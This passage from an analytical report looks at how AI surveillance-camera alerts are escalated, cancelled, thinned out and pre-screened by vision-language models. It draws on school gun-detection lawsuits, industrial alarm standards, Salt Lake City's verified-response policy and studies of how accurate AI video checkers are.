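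According to Henin's complaint, a school district spokesman said the gunman "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read", and Omnilert's chief executive acknowledged that the system "does not work perfectly all the time." Henin's lawyers also allege that, after the shooting, Omnilert removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" from its website and added a warning about false alerts.

Omnilert calls missing a real gun "the worst possible outcome", and Antioch shows why. A vendor choosing a detection threshold will worry far more about another miss like that than about a few thousand pictures of phones and crisps. A reviewer spends a moment on each of those pictures, and the school's staff deal with whatever follows.

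Suppose that a lower threshold would add 10 false alerts a day and catch one gunman every ten years who would otherwise go unnoticed. Over those ten years, staff would have to review 36,500 extra false alerts. At two minutes each, that would take about 1,200 hours, which would be well worth spending to prevent a shooting. But if one cancellation in 6,600 failed, those alerts would also lead to five or six more armed responses to students who had done nothing, and any of those could end in a death. A lower threshold is therefore much easier to defend if cancellations are reliable.

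Greater sensitivity might not have helped at Antioch. If the gun was too far away for the camera to get a clear picture, or the gunman kept it hidden until he fired, a lower threshold could have added false alerts without detecting him. Days after the shooting, the district installed a different kind of weapons detection system, from Evolv, and later approved such equipment for all its high schools.

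One lawsuit blames Omnilert for missing a gun and the other for reporting one that wasn't there, so they seem to push the company in opposite directions. Eberhart (2026), in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held liable*, describes the Kenwood case as a test of the accuracy that vendors promise. But the order the students want is mostly about procedures, and a school could meet the procedural demands without making the software any more likely to miss a gun.

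### Keeping a cancelled alert cancelled

Each alert should have one current status that everyone sees. If the link in the text message had opened a page with "Cancelled at 7:06" across the picture, the principal would almost certainly have noticed, and any screenshot she took would have shown the same words. Using the app, as the inspector general advised, could achieve this if the app shows the cancellation on the alert itself and not in another notification. A screenshot taken before the cancellation would still look urgent, so the picture should also include an alert number that a police dispatcher can look up before sending anyone. Roseville's dispatchers already make a similar check when they ask whether a listed car is still wanted.

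A cancellation also has to reach everyone who could act on the alert. At Kenwood that included the precinct, which wasn't part of the review but could send patrol cars. The liaison officer who helped cancel the alert could have recorded the decision in the police dispatch system, where the person who took the 7:17 call would have found it.

Sending the alert to fewer people would be simpler still. If all 15 recipients are equally likely to miss a cancellation, cutting the list to five removes two-thirds of the risk. The school system could also hold back the awareness messages until its safety staff had made a decision, but in a real shooting this would delay the warning to people in the building, and two minutes could matter a great deal. As a compromise, the messages could go out automatically if nobody had reviewed the alert within two minutes, which would have been just long enough at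 Kenwood.

Finally, one named person on duty should have the authority to reopen a cancelled alert. A principal may know something the central office doesn't, so she needs a way to challenge its decision. The school system now tells administrators with concerns to contact either the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools. That is better than leaving them to call the police, but the two directors could disagree, and both may be unavailable in the evening. The principal said she had tried to reach safety staff, so having someone answer the phone matters more than who is listed as the contact.

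This rule shouldn't delay anyone who sees a gun in person. They have new evidence and should call the police immediately. A dispatcher can ask whether the caller saw the weapon in person or in a picture from an alert. If it was in a picture, the dispatcher can ask for the alert number and check whether staff have cancelled the alert.

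## How can the number of alerts be brought within what staff can handle?

Baltimore County's safety staff had few enough alerts to judge each one properly. A control room with far more alerts has to hire people or cut the number. Refineries and chemical plants have had a guide to cutting alarms since 1999, when EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, first issued its Publication 191. The fourth edition came out in late 2024, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024). ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, and IEC 62682, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, are standards that cover the same subject.

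### Every alarm needs a response

ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". If an event requires no action from the operator, the system can record it but shouldn't interrupt anyone.

To apply this rule, a team goes through every type of alarm, a process engineers call rationalisation. For each type, the team writes down what sets it off, what happens if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how urgent it is. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) has separate clauses on justifying each alarm and on removing those that fail. A railway could review its camera alerts in the same way:

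| Question | Person on the tracks | Litter on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if nobody responds? | A train may hit the person | Cleaners find it on their next round |
| What should the operator do? | Stop the trains and call station staff | Nothing |
| How much time is there? | Until the next train | Hours |
| Decision | Keep, high priority | Record only |

A full review takes a lot of work, so *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the IChemE Safety Centre, part of Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, suggests that an existing plant can start with "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. It also suggests checking any proposed change against the past month's or year's alarms. A surveillance control room could likewise check a change against its alert log before making it, to see how many alerts the change would have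 removed and which known incidents it would have missed.

### How many alarms can one operator handle?

The IChemE Safety Centre's guide gives these benchmarks for each operator's desk:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Time spent in an alarm flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |
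| Alarms active for more than about a day | fewer than 5 | more than 20 |
| Share of all alarms from the ten most frequent | under 1% | over 5% |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. About 80 per cent of alarms should have low priority, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high. If half of them are marked high priority, staff can't use the label to decide which to handle first.

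The cut-offs vary between guides. Emerson's *Alarm Management by Numbers* sets its limits for action at 18 alarms an hour and 5 per cent of the time in flood, both more lenient than those in the table. Most of the IChemE Safety Centre's targets come from ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), which is still the current edition. But the Centre's EEMUA figures come from the third edition of EEMUA's guide, and the fourth may have changed them.

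These numbers are less well supported than their wide use suggests. They are based on the assumption that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the fault and see the plant return to normal. Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, calls 12 alarms an hour a reasonable starting point but says more research on human performance is needed to validate the published targets.

They also come from industrial plants. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that other industries will need to recalibrate them, and its guide reports no trial in a surveillance control room. EEMUA says other sectors can use much of its guidance if they interpret it appropriately, and mentions training in rail and nuclear power.

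The average of 12 alerts an hour may transfer reasonably well to cameras. A reviewer who needs three minutes for each alert would spend 36 minutes of every hour on them, which leaves some slack. The definition of a flood as ten alerts in ten minutes transfers badly, because those ten would take the same reviewer half an hour, and even four in ten minutes would be too many to keep up with.

A reviewer can meet the target of one alert every ten minutes on average even if all 144 of the day's alerts arrive between 5 and 6 p.m. For this reason, Chemical Engineering's *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* recommends looking at graphs instead of averages. It says that floods of hundreds of alarms every ten minutes, lasting for hours, are common.

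Removing too many alerts can leave staff less aware of what is going on. According to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016), meeting EEMUA's recommendations may mean removing nine out of ten alarms, and companies struggle to do this while maintaining operators' awareness.

### What each method costs

**Removing an alert type** is the easiest method, but staff then get no alerts about real events of that type. This is acceptable if nobody would have responded anyway, as with litter at Willesden Green. It is harder to justify when the reason is a staff shortage, because the events still matter.

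**Raising the threshold** removes real alerts along with false ones, as in the depot example, where it removed the alerts for six of 18 intruders. Fewer real alerts are lost if staff set the threshold for each camera separately. If a camera facing a tree sends 90 of a site's 100 false alerts, staff have no reason to make the other cameras less sensitive.

**Merging repeats** turns several alerts about the same thing into one. A simple rule would merge alerts of the same type from the same place within ten minutes. However, a new event that starts during those ten minutes could be merged into the old alert and missed. If incidents at a busy gate occur at random, twice an hour on average, the chance that another starts within the ten minutes is about 28 per cent. At a gate with one incident a week, it is 0.1 per cent. The merged alert should therefore sound again if something changes, for example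 if a second person appears.

**Requiring a second sensor** removes false alerts only if the second sensor can distinguish a real event from a harmless one. Some burglar alarm companies listen to live sound from the building before they call the police. *Responses to the Problem of False Burglar Alarms*, a guide for US police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, reports that most of those calls were still false: 80 per cent in London, 82 per cent in Salt Lake City, 92 per cent in Burien, Washington, and 96 per cent in Fremont, California. A second sensor can also suppress correct alerts, as in the fence example, where the share of missed intruders nearly doubled.

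**Temporary suppression**, which engineers call shelving, silences an alert that has become a nuisance and turns it back on after a set time. If workers repairing a fence from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. keep triggering the intruder alert, a guard can shelve it for those eight hours, though a real intruder could slip in among the workers during that time. Without automatic expiry, a guard who forgets to turn the alert back on leaves the fence unprotected until someone notices.

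**Ranking** only determines which alerts are delayed or missed when there are too many, and possible harm alone is a poor guide to the order. Suppose two alerts arrive together and each takes three minutes to handle. One, for an unattended bag, scores 10 for possible harm, and staff should check it within 20 minutes. The other, for a confused man walking towards a railway tunnel, scores 8, and staff have four minutes to stop him. A reviewer who starts with the bag finishes the man's alert after six minutes, which is too late, while one who starts with the man finishes both in time.

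### From 600 alerts an hour to 40

In this invented example, a city's cameras send 600 alerts an hour to four reviewers. Each alert takes three minutes to judge, so the reviewers can handle 80 an hour. About 100 events a week need a response, and the software sends alerts for 90 of them. Each of those events produces four alerts on average, and so does each false alarm.

| | Alerts an hour | Reviewers needed | Real events among the alerts, per week | Real events the four reviewers see |
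|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 600 | 30 | 90 | 39 |
| After merging repeats | 150 | 7.5 | 87 | 46 |
| After also removing types without a response | 40 | 2 | 80 | 80 |

Merging alerts loses three real events because the system treats a new incident as an old one. Removing alert types loses seven more. Nobody had planned a response to loitering alerts, for example, but a few of the people loitering were about to commit a robbery.

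The system now reports 80 real events instead of 90, but the reviewers see twice as many real events as before. At the start, they could open only 13 per cent of the alerts, though they saw a larger share of the events because each one produced about four alerts. Merging alone removes three-quarters of the alerts, but the team sees only seven more events, because each event loses its repeated chances of being seen and 150 alerts an hour is still nearly twice what four people can judge.

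Eight reviewers, however, could judge 160 alerts an hour, so after merging they would have time for all 150, although with almost no slack. Removing the other types would then mean missing seven real events, and the only benefit would be shorter waits. Whether to remove a type therefore depends on staffing as well as on the alerts, and a city that later hires more people should reconsider what it turned off.

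Even at the end, the reviewers judge 84 alerts for every real event. Each reviewer gets ten alerts an hour, which is within the industrial limit of 12 but above the target of six.

### When too many still arrive

A football match or a storm can overload a team that copes well on an ordinary day. One safeguard is to limit how many alerts each reviewer gets in an hour. If the limit is 12, two reviewers on a night shift receive the 24 most urgent alerts each hour, and eight reviewers on a match day receive the 96 most urgent. Somebody has to decide in advance which types of alert the system holds back first, because reviewers won't have time to decide when too many alerts are arriving.

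Having extra staff on call helps if they arrive early enough. Suppose two reviewers can judge 40 alerts an hour and alerts start arriving at 70 an hour. Two more reviewers take 20 minutes to reach their desks, by which time ten alerts are waiting. The four of them can judge 80 an hour, only ten more than are arriving, so they need another hour to clear the backlog.

If extra staff aren't available, the control room can declare an overload. Reviewers then see only the most urgent types of alert, and the system notifies everyone who relies on the other types that nobody is reviewing them. A station manager can then send someone to walk along the platforms. The alert rate that starts an overload should be higher than the rate that ends it, as in the industrial definition of an alarm flood, so that the room doesn't keep switching back and forth. The system should also keep the alerts it held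 back, so that someone can check later what was missed.

Without such a rule, the system's default settings decide what happens. Suppose that 40 alerts an hour arrive for one reviewer, who can judge 20:

| Default | What happens to the other 20 each hour | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Silent drop | They disappear | Nobody |
| Unattended queue | They wait, and 20 more join them every hour | Staff who look at the queue |
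| Automatic escalation | They go to the police | The police |

Automatic escalation can take much more staff time than reviewing alerts, although it seems the safest option because somebody does respond. If each alert occupies one police officer for 30 minutes, 20 alerts an hour will keep ten officers busy, while one more reviewer could have judged all 20. Officers who keep finding nothing may also start to treat these calls as unimportant, leaving alerts to wait with the police instead of in the control room.

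Automatic escalation still makes sense for a few types of alert. Alerts about people on railway tracks, for example, are rare, and a train could arrive before a reviewer responds. Most other unanswered alerts should go to a second reviewer and then to a supervisor, with a note that nobody has checked them, since the police could otherwise mistake them for confirmed threats.

### Salt Lake City stops answering unchecked alarms

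Burglar alarms had all three problems long before AI cameras. When an alarm goes off, a monitoring centre usually phones the building and calls the police if nobody answers. If the building is empty, the alarm is in effect escalated automatically. *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020) puts the proportion of US police responses to alarms that are false at 94 to 99 per cent.

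Alarm calls in Salt Lake City, Utah, queued for so long that officers took 40 minutes on average to arrive, and sometimes two and a half hours, according to the police department's *The False Alarm Solution* (2001). Some alarm salespeople were still promising customers a quick response. The police also stopped responding to owners with too many false alarms. Most of those owners hadn't arranged for anyone else to come, so nobody responded when their alarms rang.

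Fines didn't solve the problem. A stricter ordinance in 1994 cut false alarms by 16 per cent in its first year, but they rose by 13 per cent the next. From 1 December 2000, the city therefore required "verified response", meaning that someone had to see signs of a crime before the police would attend. This was usually a private guard, who looked for an open door or a broken window and was not supposed to go inside. Police continued to answer panic and robbery alarms, which a person sets off deliberately.

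Blackstone and his colleagues give these figures:

| Year | Police responses to alarms | Average response time, most urgent calls | Burglaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 10,542 | 10 min 3 s | 2,831 |
| 1999 | 8,236 | 9 min 2 s | 2,244 |
| 2000 | 9,439 | 12 min 4 s | 2,169 |
| 2001 | 898 | 11 min 12 s | 2,209 |
| 2002 | 803 | 5 min 32 s | 2,512 |
| 2003 | 658 | 4 min 5 s | 2,350 |
| 2016 | 350 | 6 min 8 s | 1,727 |

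The effect on workload is clear. Police responses fell by 90 per cent in a year and did not return to their earlier level. Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response* puts the time saved in the first year at 8,482 officer hours. Private guards took over the checking. They typically arrived within 6 to 15 minutes and charged about $35 a visit, while a police visit cost the city about $60.

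The effect on response times is less clear, because the official figures conflict. In 2001 the police reported that the response time for urgent calls had dropped from five minutes to three. In a later summary, they reported an improvement of nearly one minute. In the table, the time falls by more than half, but mostly in 2002, a year after the alarm calls had disappeared. Blackstone and colleagues suggest that the department needed time to adapt. That is possible, but they also mention that the region rebuilt its motorways during the period. A change in how the police measured the times could also produce a similar drop.

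Burglaries rose by 16 per cent in the first two years and later fell well below the old level. Blackstone and his colleagues estimated what would have happened without the rule by building a "synthetic" Salt Lake City, a weighted average of other cities that resembled it before 2001. The real city had about 560 fewer burglaries a year than the synthetic one, a reduction of 26 per cent. They write that they "do not claim causation", and their caution is justified because they had only nine cities to choose from and burglaries in Salt Lake City had already dropped by 23 per cent between 1998 and 2000. There is decent evidence that the rule caused no lasting surge in burglary, but only weak evidence that it prevented any burglaries.

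The police table lists 64 valid alarms in 2000 and five in 2001, but the 2001 figure probably covers only alarms that went straight to the police. It can't include all the cases that guards found, because Security Sales & Integration's *False Alarms Drop 88% in Salt Lake City* reports that guards called the police to 12 burglaries in January and February 2001 alone. The drop therefore doesn't show that the rule caused real events to be missed.

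Arrests are a better but still rough guide. Police arrested six burglars on 720 responses in the first nine months, compared with five on 10,200 responses in 1999. (The same report elsewhere gives 8,213 responses for 1999.) Each trip became about 17 times as likely to end in an arrest, but verified response mostly saved the police useless trips, since they caught only slightly more burglars.

### Other cities and the industry's objections

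Results elsewhere vary widely. Over two years, false alarms reaching the police fell by 97 per cent in Milwaukee but by 7 per cent in Broomfield, Colorado. An officer in Broomfield told Blackstone and his colleagues that the city rarely fined anyone and let officers answer alarms when they had time. Alarm owners therefore had little reason to pay for a guard.

Milder rules usually achieve less. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that requiring alarm companies to try two phone numbers before calling the police reduces false alarms by around 25 to 40 per cent. Giving alarms a lower priority doesn't reduce their number.

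The alarm industry has fought verified response in many cities, partly on safety grounds. According to Security Sales & Integration's *Utah Police Say Alarm Association's Efforts to Halt New False Alarm Law*, the state's alarm association warned in newspaper advertisements that murder, rape and assault often accompany burglaries. When Sandy Springs, Georgia, considered a similar rule, Stan Martin, whose industry coalition was suing the city, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that owners might check their own alarms and meet a burglar. This is a serious objection, because worried homeowners can easily end up checking alarms that the rule meant guards to check.

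Another argument is that people don't want the change. SecurityInfoWatch's *Verified Response Law Isn't Working* cites a survey of Salt Lake City voters in which 65 per cent thought the police should answer alarms without waiting for verification. An industry foundation paid for the survey, but the result is believable, since most people would like a police officer to come. The survey doesn't show whether voters would still want this if it meant waiting 40 minutes.

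The alarm industry also had money at stake. Blackstone and his colleagues found that Salt Lake City had 62 per cent fewer new alarm permits in the five years after the change than in the five years before. Alarm companies had told the police in 2001 that sales were unaffected.

Seattle police received about 13,000 burglar alarm calls in 2023, and 4 per cent were linked to confirmed crimes, according to *Seattle Police Will Need Supporting Evidence to Respond to Alarm Calls*. Since 1 October 2024, officers have not responded to alarms from a door or motion sensor alone. The Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms* lists the supporting evidence it accepts as audio, video, a panic alarm or an eyewitness.

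Margulies (2025), in *Seattle's Lesson on Verified Response*, complains that 65,000 customers got less than a month's notice and no public hearing. Salt Lake City had held a hearing and then given companies almost three months to prepare, which seems much fairer. The head of a local alarm company told Fox News that she feared crime would rise. Overall crime fell by 18 per cent in 2025, according to Seattle Police Department's *2025 SPD Year in Review* (2026), but that figure covers every kind of crime and doesn't show the alarm rule's effect.

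Four per cent of 13,000 is 520 crimes a year. The most important figure is how many of those now get no police response because nobody had a camera or a witness. Accepting video as evidence also shifts part of the problem to whoever judges it, as at Kenwood, where police responded because of a picture.

### Signs that escalation is failing

A control room can detect most of these failures from its own records, if it measures the right things:

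- **Unanswered share.** This should include alerts that expired or that the system acknowledged by itself, as it did with 25,000 at Willesden Green.
- **Slowest tenth of answers.** If staff answer 90 alerts in one minute and ten in 40 minutes, the average is 4.9 minutes, which sounds fine.
- **Bulk dismissals.** Someone who closes 30 alerts in ten seconds hasn't looked at them. There may be a good reason, such as a broken camera, but then somebody should repair or shelve the camera.
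- **Disabled alert types.** The list should show who turned off each type, why, and when it comes back on. A list that only grows suggests that staff are using it to manage their workload.

None of these measures reveals events that the software missed or that reviewers wrongly dismissed. For that, the control room needs staged tests like those the French committee recommended, and it should follow each one all the way to the person who would respond. This invented set of 20 tests shows why:

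| Stage | Tests that got this far |
|---|---|
| Someone staged an event | 20 |
| The software sent an alert | 16 |
| A reviewer opened it within two minutes | 12 |
| The reviewer judged it correctly | 11 |
| The message reached someone who could respond | 8 |

A vendor could report that the software caught 80 per cent of the events, but alerts for only 40 per cent reached anyone who could help. Better software could save at most the four events that the software missed. Another four were lost because reviewers were delayed, and three more were lost after a reviewer had made the right decision.

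The tests should include busy hours, because results from a quiet Tuesday morning reveal little about how reviewers perform on a Saturday night. Reviewers shouldn't know when a test is coming, but the police must, and a test should never send armed officers to a scene. Some tests should end with the alert being cancelled, to check that everyone who received it learns of the cancellation.

Twenty tests are enough to find a serious problem but not to rule one out. Even if all 20 succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent. Five tests a week would produce 260 in a year, and if all of those succeeded, the failure rate would probably be below about 1.2 per cent.

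Staged tests are also harder to game than the other measures. A manager who turns off half the alert types will see fewer unanswered alerts, faster answers and fewer bulk dismissals within a week. But if the tests cover the disabled types, the share of staged events that get a response will fall.

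## Can AI agents sort the alerts before people see them?

Thresholds and merging rules treat all alerts of the same type the same way. A vision-language model can examine the video for each alert, give a verdict and write down a reason. If the verdicts are good, reviewers get a much shorter list. But if the model dismisses a real event, nothing prompts anyone to look at it.

### A cheap detector and an expensive checker

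The usual design has two stages, as in NVIDIA's *Alert Verification*. A small object detector runs on every feed, and fixed rules turn what it finds into candidate alerts, such as a person in a closed area. The larger model looks only at those clips. NVIDIA's *Alert Verification Microservice* describes what happens to each candidate:

1. The alert arrives with a camera name, a start and end time, and a category such as "collision".
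2. The service fetches the video for that period.
3. It sends the model the video and a question written for that category, with details from the alert filled in.
4. The model returns its reasoning and a verdict. The service records the alert as confirmed, rejected or, if the check failed, unverified.

In the manual's example, the first stage reports a possible collision between four vehicles at a junction over 54 seconds. The model has to choose between "collision" and "no collision". If the cars missed each other but one driver got out and punched another, "no collision" would be the right answer, and the assault would not appear on the list unless another rule had detected it.

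The model may also receive very little of the video. The default in that manual is five frames per clip. Five frames spread over 54 seconds would be more than ten seconds apart. They would be enough to show wrecked cars but could easily miss a punch.

Some products also check alerts against other records. *How Agentic AI Security Solves the Scale Problem in Physical Security* (Ashok, 2026), a marketing article for Ambient.ai, describes software that compares "door forced open" alerts with video and data from the door system.

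### What does a check cost?

In May 2026, NVIDIA timed the process on a machine with two graphics processors (GPUs), one for the detector and one for the model. With one camera, the model took an average of 0.22 seconds to check a clip of about six seconds, according to NVIDIA's *Alert Verification Performance*. With 60 cameras, each check took 1.41 seconds, but the model ran several at once and completed 337 a minute.

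That is about 20,000 checks an hour, which would take 1,000 reviewers spending three minutes on each. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for the model's GPU, each check would cost about 0.015 cents, so computing is unlikely to be the main expense.

However, those tests limited the model to one token of output, roughly a word, so they don't include the time to write a reason. In figures for the next release, also titled *Alert Verification Performance*, allowing 100 tokens raised the average delay from 0.61 to 2.99 seconds in one configuration with 20 cameras.

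The alternative is to run the model on every feed continuously. NVIDIA's *RTVI-VLM Performance* reports a maximum of 51 feeds per GPU, processed in ten-second clips, or 306 clips a minute. The two-stage test needed 337 checks a minute for only 60 cameras because its busy scenes produced more than five candidates per camera per minute. The first stage therefore saves little computing on the larger model unless candidates are rare. At one candidate per camera per hour, the same GPU could check alerts from 20,000 cameras, though the detectors would need many other GPUs.

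Alerts can also queue up at the checker, as they do with human reviewers. On another of NVIDIA's test machines, the average delay was 0.88 seconds with 20 cameras and 38 seconds with 40, and most of the increase was waiting time. NVIDIA warns of this backlog and mentions a default five-second limit for checks by a remote model. In a busy hour, many checks could time out and leave their alerts unverified. A control room that hides unverified alerts would then miss the most alerts when it was busiest, and one that shows them would send large numbers of them to its staff.

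NVIDIA's performance tables cover speed but not accuracy. The setup guide mentions an option that cuts the model's delay by about 20 per cent and its accuracy by about 1 per cent, but the guide doesn't give the model's accuracy without that option.

### A plain list beat the graph agent

*What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke, 2026) is a better source on accuracy. It used 799 clips, 499 of them violent, from XD-Violence, a collection of films, web videos and news footage. The task was to decide whether a security operator needed to look at each clip. Two people who answered the same question for a sample of the clips almost always agreed with the collection's labels.

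Separate programs first described the picture every four seconds, listed objects, identified sounds and transcribed speech. The researchers then gave the same observations to the same language model in three ways, and compared the results with a single model that received the clip itself. They scored each system by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

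| System | What the deciding model received | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | The video and its sound | 0.968 |
| Flat text | Every observation in one list, in order of time | 0.967 |
| Graph agent | Tools for looking up observations and the links between them | 0.935 |
| Message passing | Reports from three agents, plus answers to follow-up questions | 0.930 |

Before running the systems, Mokhtari and colleagues set several hypotheses, including that a shared graph of evidence would work better than messages between agents. The measured difference was 0.005, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.011 to 0.020, which didn't support that hypothesis. With a larger language model, the graph agent did beat message passing, mainly because message passing got worse, but flat text still beat both.

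They then tried to improve the graph agent on 151 other clips, where flat text scored 0.946. Adding summaries from the graph to the flat text lowered the score to 0.926, and having the model explore the same information with tools over several turns lowered it to 0.896.

The researchers also examined 40 clips that the graph agent got wrong and flat text got right. The agent stopped before reaching the incident in ten of them, and in another nine it read the decisive evidence but still answered wrongly. One clip's observations included a man with a bloodied face, a pistol, a low-confidence detection of machine-gun fire in the soundtrack and a line of speech about being shot in the head. The agent opened the whole clip, searched for guns and answered "No".

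The flat-text pipeline took about 20.4 GPU-seconds per clip, roughly three times the single model's 6.2, though the stages ran on different hardware, so the ratio is approximate. The extra computation may still be worthwhile if investigators want to ask more questions about the same footage later, because the observations are already stored. For a single decision, though, a buyer has good reason to ask whether a product with several agents performs better than one model given the clip.

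Adding sound raised flat text's F1 by 0.012 on clips that had speech or other useful sound. That gain may not apply to systems whose cameras record no sound.

These scores would look much worse in a control room. As in CamVLM's main test, incidents were far more common than in ordinary footage. On the 151 clips, flat text had a precision of 93.6 per cent and a recall of 95.7 per cent, which works out at 88 of 92 violent clips caught and 6 of 59 normal clips wrongly flagged. Suppose a detector sends the same system 1,000 candidates, of which only ten are real:

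real events passed on = 10 × 88 ÷ 92 ≈ 9.6

false alerts passed on = 990 × 6 ÷ 59 ≈ 101

Only about 9 per cent of the remaining alerts would be correct, but the list would be 89 per cent shorter and contain nearly all the real events. That would be very useful if the results held for real security footage. Nobody has shown that they do, and the researchers make no claim about it.

### Small models looking at single frames

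Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026), in *VESSI*, tested a simpler system on 950 crime videos from UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance footage. The system took one frame per second and asked a model the same yes-or-no question in three wordings, such as whether the frame showed fighting. The researchers checked 5,909 frames by hand to measure the models' mistakes.

| Model | Frames with visible crime flagged | Other frames wrongly flagged | Crime videos with at least one flag |
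|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25.4% | 6.4% | 66.9% |
| LLaVA | 40.7% | 17.8% | 74.1% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78.3% | 55.0% | 95.6% |
| InstructBLIP | 94.7% | 82.0% | 99.1% |

InstructBLIP caught nearly everything, but only because it almost always answered "yes". Cavasin and colleagues call the more cautious Qwen2.5-VL the most reliable. On 50 normal videos, it flagged at least one frame in only 1.5 per cent of checks. But it flagged nothing in a third of the crime videos and in more than three-quarters of the shooting videos.

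According to the paper's summary, that model also cut "review time" by more than 85 per cent. This figure compares the computer's processing time with the length of the video. If 100 minutes of footage took 15 minutes to process, the saving would be 85 per cent even if a police officer still had to review every frame. The experiment didn't time any human reviewers.

The misses were also far from independent. The hand-checked videos had an average of 36 frames showing the crime. If Qwen2.5-VL had a separate 25 per cent chance of recognising the crime in each frame, it would have flagged practically every video. A model that fails to recognise a crime in one frame evidently tends to fail in the next, so showing it more of the same scene helps less than it would if the misses were independent.

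With one wording of the question, LLaVA answered "uncertain" for 80 per cent of the hand-checked frames, and the system treated those answers as "no alert". Sending those frames to people would have been safer but would have saved very little work.

All four models are small, and the newest dates from early 2025, so current models may do much better. The results still give reason not to judge a checker by how few false alerts it lets through.

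### What does "95 per cent cleared" count?

Ashok claims that Ambient.ai's software is "clearing 95% of door sensor alerts automatically". Suppose a company has 10,000 door alerts in a month, and 20 of them are real break-ins. Two very different systems could make the same claim:

| System | Alerts cleared | Break-ins cleared | Break-ins left for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises every break-in | 9,500 | 0 | 20 |
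| Clears alerts at random | 9,500 | 19 | 1 |

The vendor did the counting, and the article gives no method, time period or number of missed events. The 94 per cent claimed for one Ambient.ai customer, mentioned earlier, lacks the same details. Most door alerts are probably harmless, because people often hold doors open, so clearing 95 per cent may be reasonable. But the larger the share of harmless alerts, the weaker the percentage is as evidence of the software's skill.

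Ashok adds that teams resolve over 80 per cent of alerts in less than a minute. This figure measures speed, so it would also rise if staff closed alerts without looking at them.

Other vendors give readers even less to check. NVIDIA's *How to Build an Autonomous Video Analytics Agent for Live Camera Feeds* promises "high accuracy in critical environments" without giving a figure. Elsewhere, NVIDIA says such agents can determine the "true intent" behind an action, which is much harder than seeing whether two cars touched. Milestone Systems' *From frontier model to trusted real world video intelligence* (2026) is more cautious, acknowledging a "significant gap" between describing a video and reliably supporting operational decisions. Milestone has a reason to emphasise this gap because it sells models adapted to close it, but the studies of violent and criminal footage also suggest that the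 gap exists.

A claim like this is useful only if readers also know how many real events were among the alerts before the software sorted them and how many were left afterwards. Someone has to identify those events without relying on the software's own sorting.

### Brake lights, bears and a clown

Many people already receive AI descriptions from their home security cameras. Hindustan Times' *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?*, a 2026 Wall Street Journal report, describes a Houston woman whose Wyze camera mistook the brake lights of her neighbour's car for flames and reported that the neighbour's house was on fire. The camera later reported a reflection in her window as a tornado.

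Ring, another home camera brand, told a customer that a dark-coloured bear was walking on his property when the animal was actually a raccoon. Wyze says its descriptions are usually accurate and improving, and Ring says its descriptions may occasionally be imprecise. Neither company gave an error rate, and a handful of anecdotes among millions of users are too few to estimate one from. But they show that a wrong description can be as specific and confidently worded as a right one.

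One customer put on a clown mask from a horror film and stared into his camera. The alert read that a person was standing on the porch and looking around. This was accurate, but it left out the mask, which most people would want to know about. A checker that relied on such descriptions could dismiss an important event even when the descriptions were accurate.

The woman in Houston found the error by playing the video. If the camera had made the opposite error and described a burning house as a parked car with its lights on, she would have had no reason to look.

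### How many dismissals should staff check?

Some products can hide dismissed alerts from operators. A manual distributed by ADI Global Distribution, a supplier of security equipment, describes a checker that rejects an alarm if it can't confirm a person or vehicle. During an evaluation period, operators can open the rejected alarms. Afterwards, the customer can have the system send them straight to the event history, so they never appear in the operators' list.

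A sensible precaution is to keep checking a random sample. Suppose staff examine 300 dismissed alerts and find no real events. If the true share of real events among the dismissals were 1 per cent, the chance of such a clean sample would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If staff check a random sample of 300 dismissed alerts and find no real events, they can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 1 per cent of all dismissals were real events. (The limit is roughly three divided by the sample size.) Among a million dismissals, there could still be up to about 10,000 missed events. To lower that limit to 100, staff would have to check about 30,000 dismissals without finding a real event, which would take 1,500 hours at three minutes each.

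The sample is even weaker when real events are rare. Suppose the checker wrongly dismisses all 500 of the year's real events, among a million dismissals in total. A random sample of 300 dismissals would still contain no real events 86 per cent of the time.

Testing the checker on known events is much more efficient. If staff give it 300 clips of real incidents and it dismisses none, they can be 95 per cent confident that it dismisses less than about 1 per cent of such events. If there are 500 real events a year, it would dismiss at most about five. The clips could come from police reports, complaints and staged tests, as long as they resemble what the cameras normally film and the model hasn't trained on them. Old incidents that staff learned about only through the system's alerts are less suitable, because they leave out whatever the system tends to miss.

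Staff still need to check random samples of dismissed alerts to find kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to test. They can also check more of the dismissals where a miss is likely or would be serious, such as those from cameras in dark areas or about possible weapons. They should judge the video before reading the model's output. Sampling has to continue after the evaluation period because an AI checker can get worse when someone moves a camera or updates the model.

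### When detector and checker make the same mistake

A second stage can remove false alerts, but it can't recover an event the detector missed. It also receives no alerts to check if the detector stops working. NVIDIA's system has a known fault of this kind. After the detection software crashes and restarts, the software doesn't automatically reconnect to the cameras, so alerts stop.

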